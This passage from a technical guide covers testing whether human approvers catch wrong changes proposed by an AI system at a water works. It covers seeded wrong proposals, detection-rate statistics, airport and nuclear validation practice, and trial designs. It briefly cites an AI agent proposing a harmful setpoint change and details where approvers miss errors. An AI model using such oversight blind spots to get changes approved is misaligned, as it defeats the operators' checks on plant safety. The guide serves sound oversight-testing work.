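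Existing procedures may also be too slow for the number of changes an AI system can propose. If it suggests 40 retunings a week and each review needs six hours of staff time, reviews will take 240 hours a week, the work of about six full-time engineers. A half-hour checklist for minor changes would cut this to 20 hours if all 40 were minor. That saving gives managers a reason to classify more changes as minor, so someone outside the project should regularly check a sample of those decisions.

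The AI system is itself part of the plant's equipment. CISA and its partners advise owners to integrate it like any other new control technology and test its effects on safety. Under the guidance to the US rule, changes include revisions to computer programs, and arguably a supplier's update to the AI model. The water works should therefore open a change record before it installs a new version or lets the AI system propose changes to another kind of setting.

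## Testing whether approvers catch wrong proposals

An approval log can't show whether a gate works, because it records what people decided but not whether the proposals were right. In this invented example, two plants each log 1,000 proposals and 980 approvals:

| | Wrong proposals | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent AI system, attentive approver | 20 | 20 | 0 | 98% |
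| Poor AI system, inattentive approver | 100 | 2 | 18 | 98% |

An approver who rejects 2% of proposals at random will let through about 98 of every 100 wrong changes. Waiting for the consequences would expose only some of them, since a badly placed alarm limit can go unnoticed for months. It also wouldn't show whether a rejected proposal would have worked, because that change is never made.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that tests of human oversight under the EU AI Act will range from checklists to studies of whether overseers detect and override bad outputs. A checklist can confirm that a gate has a reject button, but to find out whether approvers reject the right proposals, testers have to give them proposals already known to be right or wrong.

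### Simulator sessions, replays and trial periods

In a simulator session, approvers work through a simulated shift while testers insert deliberately wrong proposals, called seeds. The seeds should cover every kind of error that worries the plant's staff, from a wrong unit to harm in a neighbouring vessel. They should also pass the plant's automatic checks, because wrong proposals normally reach approvers only if they pass those checks. A setpoint of 34 metres is a poor seed if software would block it. Lowering the leaking drum's setpoint, as the agent did in Vyas and Mercangöz's experiment, is a good seed for a gate without a simulation check.

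In a replay, the software shows the approver the plant's readings from a past incident, up to the moment before a harmful change, and presents that change as a proposal. The readings are realistic, and engineers know how the incident ended. Approvers may remember the incident, so testers should disguise the names and dates or use an incident from another site.

In a trial period, the AI system makes real proposals from live data and approvers judge them, but the software doesn't change any settings. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a similar start at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. The assistant would at first only read data and give advice. In a later stage, it would also issue commands for operators to confirm. During a plant's trial, engineers could review a sample of the proposals without seeing the approvers' decisions.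 This would show how often the AI system is wrong and in what ways, which testers need to know to write realistic seeds. But if 2% of proposals are wrong, 200 proposals will contain only about four wrong ones. Approvers may also take less care when they know their approvals have no effect.

### How many seeded proposals a test needs

Suppose approvers reject all 29 seeded proposals in a test. If their true detection rate were 90%, the probability of that result would be 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. A lower rate would make it even less likely. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90%, which would reduce wrong changes by the factor of 10 discussed earlier for safety alarms. For other targets, the number of seeds with no misses is:

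seeds = ln(0.05) / ln(target detection rate), rounded up

| Detection rate to show | Seeds if approvers miss none | Seeds if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A test with 29 seeds will fail many good approvers. An approver who detects 95% of wrong proposals has a 23% chance of catching all 29. Testers can allow one miss by using 46 seeds, but they must decide this before the test starts. If they keep adding seeds after a miss until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

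The calculation also assumes that each decision is independent and has the same chance of success. If all 29 decisions are made by one operator or concern the same seed, the result describes that operator or how easy that seed is to catch. A test of the gate needs a variety of operators and seeds.

A total can hide a serious weakness, as in these invented results:

| Kind of error | Seeded | Rejected |
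|---|---|---|
| Wrong tag or unit | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong direction | 20 | 19 |
| Faulty sensor | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 53 (88%) |

If faulty sensors cause 60% of the plant's real wrong proposals and the other two kinds cause 20% each, approvers would catch about 63%, not 88%. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had a similar weakness with silent defects. Testers should therefore report the detection rate for each kind separately. Showing a 90% detection rate for each of the seven kinds in the earlier table would take at least 203 seeds in total.

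### Mixing in right proposals

An approver who rejects everything would pass a test made up only of wrong proposals. Testers therefore also need to include correct proposals, which engineers have checked in advance, and count how many of these the approvers reject.

The proportion of wrong proposals matters too, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. A session in which half the proposals are wrong would probably overstate the detection rate in normal work, and it might also overstate false rejections. But testing with a realistic proportion takes a long time. If 2% of proposals are wrong, 29 seeds must be mixed with 1,421 right proposals, and reviewing all 1,450 at five minutes each would take about 121 hours.

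Researchers often compromise on how many errors to include. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI advice in medical emergencies, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones. This mix was meant to include enough errors to measure over-reliance without making people distrust the system. The researchers placed the errors in borderline cases so that they would look realistic. A plant could use a similar mix in short sessions to find weak points, then insert deliberately wrong proposals at a much lower rate over several months to estimate everyday performance.

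### Fictional threats in airport screening

Many airports test baggage screeners during everyday work with a method called threat image projection. Software adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives to the images of 1 to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

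*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It also used results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on fictional threats also did better on real ones. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the fictional threats was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item.

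However, screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fictional ones. The scores are therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through. Likewise, a 90% score on seeded proposals may not mean that a plant's approvers catch 90% of real errors.

Scoring individuals reliably takes many test items. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. For decisions with personal consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. If an operator at the water works reviews 24 proposals a shift and 3% are seeds, the operator would need about 139 shifts to see even 100 seeds. The plant could use the combined results to judge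 its gate, but it would have too few results per operator to rank them reliably.

Scores at the airport also rose over the four years. Screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the stored images. By the final six months, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images, more than any screener saw. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%, and a plant should retire familiar seeds for the same reason.

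Some inserted images look artificial, which can make the threat easier to spot. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners with 600 such images. About one in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the laptop and belt beside it. Poor alignment made threats easier to spot, but the overall effect was small. Without it, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

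If a tester writes seeded proposals by hand, they could have similar giveaways, such as an unusual phrase or a missing record number. It would be better to let the AI system produce the error itself, for instance by giving it last week's electricity prices.

The airport's data had no usable false alarm rate, because screeners also reject ordinary bags for good reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid, and the system recorded only the total number of rejections. This makes it hard to tell whether a rising score means screeners are judging better or are just more suspicious.

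*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) measured hit and false-alarm rates in a laboratory version of cancer screening. It compared having two people check each image with having one person check it among many extra test images, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of its two experiments, the extra images led to more hits and more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity (the ability to tell images with a target from those without). The groups were small and the participants weren't radiologists. The paper also cites studies of baggage screeners and cytologists (who examine cells for disease) in which bursts of frequent targets did improve sensitivity. Inserting errors is a good way to measure how well approvers catch wrong proposals, but a plant shouldn't count on it to make them better at catching them.

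### How nuclear plants validate a control room

The US nuclear regulator uses the criteria in NUREG-0711 to review whether operators can run a plant safely with a proposed control room. The latest edition of the regulator's interface guidelines (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) still refers to NUREG-0711. In the final test, called integrated system validation, crews work through scenarios on a simulator that reproduces the displays, procedures and plant behaviour.

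Many of NRC's criteria would also suit a test of an approval gate:

- **Testers** have never been part of the design team.
- **Participants** represent the people who will do the job. The sample excludes designers, people from earlier evaluations and crews chosen for their good performance.
- **Training** continues until performance is stable, but does not rehearse the test scenarios.
- **Scenarios** include heavy workloads, sudden changes in workload, fatigue and situations designed to cause errors. They don't favour easy, familiar cases or ones where only a good outcome is likely.
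- **Criteria** for passing are specific, and the applicant must resolve any failure before the design is accepted.

The NRC also asks applicants to leave a margin of error, because performance may vary more in a real plant than in a test. Applicants must also document the test's limitations, such as when production and safety don't conflict in the test as they can in a plant. This limitation matters for testing a gate because an operator in a simulator loses no production by rejecting a proposal.

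These validations use few people. *Operating Crew Performance with Advanced Technologies* (Tovar and Bowman, 2020) reports that the reactor company NuScale used three crews and 12 scenarios. The crews first had nine weeks of classroom lectures and ten weeks of simulator training. If each crew completed all 12 scenarios, with one seeded proposal in each, the test would produce 36 decisions. That is more than 29, but three crews are too few to represent all the operators who might use the gate. Papers from an expert workshop, published by the Nuclear Energy Agency (2021), discuss whether statistical inference is meaningful in control room validation.

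One response is to test in stages as the design develops, which the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) recommends because it allows more scenarios and finds problems earlier. The report's expert reviewers doubted that pooling raw data from different stages was sound, so the report combines the conclusions from each stage instead. By the same reasoning, 15 wrong proposals caught on an early approval screen and 14 caught on a redesigned one can't be treated as 29 catches from a single test.

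Students are easier to recruit than operators. *Novices as models of expert operators* describes how the NRC worked with the University of Central Florida to test students on simplified control room tasks. Students could help a plant compare early screen designs, but they wouldn't know about recent problems at the plant, such as an unreliable tank level sensor.

### Risks of seeding a live plant

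A deliberately wrong proposal, planted as a test, is dangerous on a live plant if an approver accepts it and the software writes it to the controller. The gate should mark each planted proposal where the approver can't see it, and a separate program next to the controller should block anything with that mark. Testers should try this block on a disconnected controller first. In Anthropic's test of coding approvals, the testers saw a dangerous command on the screen, but approving it never ran it.

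Blocking the write doesn't remove every risk. An operator who reads a seeded claim about a leak might send a technician to the tank or start a standby pump. The software should tell the operator that the proposal is a test as soon as they approve or reject it, or earlier if they begin to act on it, and it shouldn't insert seeded proposals during an upset. Testers should seed some errors, such as a stuck level sensor, only in a simulator, because doing so on a live plant would mean showing operators a false reading.

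Seeds may also damage trust. Operators could feel that managers are trying to trap them, or become so suspicious of the AI system that they reject good proposals. But seeing a failure can be useful. The AutoCAMS students who had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. The plant should tell operators that it uses seeds, as the airport did with its screeners, and use the results to improve the gate, not to punish people. If false rejections rise after seeding begins, testers should reduce the seeding rate.

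People behave differently when they expect a test. NRC warns that participants may try to excel because someone is watching, or may give the results they think the testers want. Simulator scores therefore probably overstate how well operators catch wrong proposals in normal work. Comparing review times in the simulator with those in the ordinary log can help reveal this problem. If operators take four minutes per proposal in the simulator but 20 seconds on a normal shift, their simulator score is a poor guide to their normal work.

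Occasionally inserting deliberately wrong proposals into normal shifts, without warning, would give a better estimate of how often approvers catch them. Operators also need to treat every suspicious proposal as real until the software reveals that it was a test. Otherwise, they might reject a real error, assume it was a test and never report the fault behind it.

### Comparing two gate designs

Suppose the water works wants to know whether adding a simulation preview to its change diff helps approvers. It could fairly compare the diff with and without the preview by using the same proposals, crews and time limits for both. Comparing this year's log with last year's wouldn't show whether the preview helped, because the AI system, the proposals and the staff may all have changed.

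Nobody should judge the same proposal twice, since they might remember it. Testers can divide the proposals into two sets of similar difficulty, with the same kinds of error in each, and divide the crews into four groups:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diff only, set 1 | Diff and preview, set 2 |
| 2 | Diff only, set 2 | Diff and preview, set 1 |
| 3 | Diff and preview, set 1 | Diff only, set 2 |
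| 4 | Diff and preview, set 2 | Diff only, set 1 |

Every crew uses both designs, and every proposal appears in both. Some crews start with one design and some with the other, so that practice and tiredness don't favour either. Habits can still carry over. For instance, operators who have used the preview may begin estimating the trend themselves. Using a separate group for each design avoids this but needs more people. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a study with separate groups in the simulated formaldehyde plant mentioned earlier, where each of four groups of 23 people had a different level of support.

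Small trials can detect only large differences between designs. If approvers catch 60% of wrong proposals with one design and 75% with another, testers need about 150 decisions on seeded proposals per design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the decisions are independent. Twenty approvers could provide these by each judging eight seeded proposals per design. If each session also includes 24 correct proposals and each review takes five minutes, a session would last 2 hours 40 minutes.

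The trial should measure how many wrong proposals approvers accept, how many right ones they reject and how long they take. These are invented results, scaled to 20 wrong proposals and 980 right ones:

| | Diff only | Diff and preview |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted | 8 (40%) | 5 (25%) |
| Right proposals rejected | 49 (5%) | 118 (12%) |
| Median decision time | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
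| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.90 | 1.85 |

The d′ values suggest that the preview made approvers more suspicious without improving their judgement. But d′ can mislead. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, told security officers to be readier to report a threat, and their d′ fell even though only their willingness to report should have changed. An alternative measure, dₐ, is more suitable for this kind of task:

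dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(detection rate) − s × z(false rejection rate))

The study supports an s of 0.6 for baggage inspection. With that value, dₐ is 1.50 for the diff alone and 1.67 with the preview, so the ranking reverses. Nobody has established the right value of s for control settings, so testers should publish the two underlying rates and let the plant weigh the costs. Here the preview prevents three more wrong changes and causes 69 more false rejections. At $20,000 per wrong change, the preview saves money only if each false rejection costs less than about $870, not counting the extra review time.

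A difference measured in one afternoon may not last. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They show that randomly switching the assistance on or off for each decision can bias the result, because experience with one decision affects the next.

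They recommend randomising people instead. Some would have the preview throughout, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it at different times. Comparing new users with experienced ones would show whether approvers get used to the preview and check less. Comparing people who have just lost it with people who never had it would show whether having it weakened or improved people's own judgement. The method assumes that the algorithm stays the same, so the water works would have to postpone updates to its AI until the trial ended.
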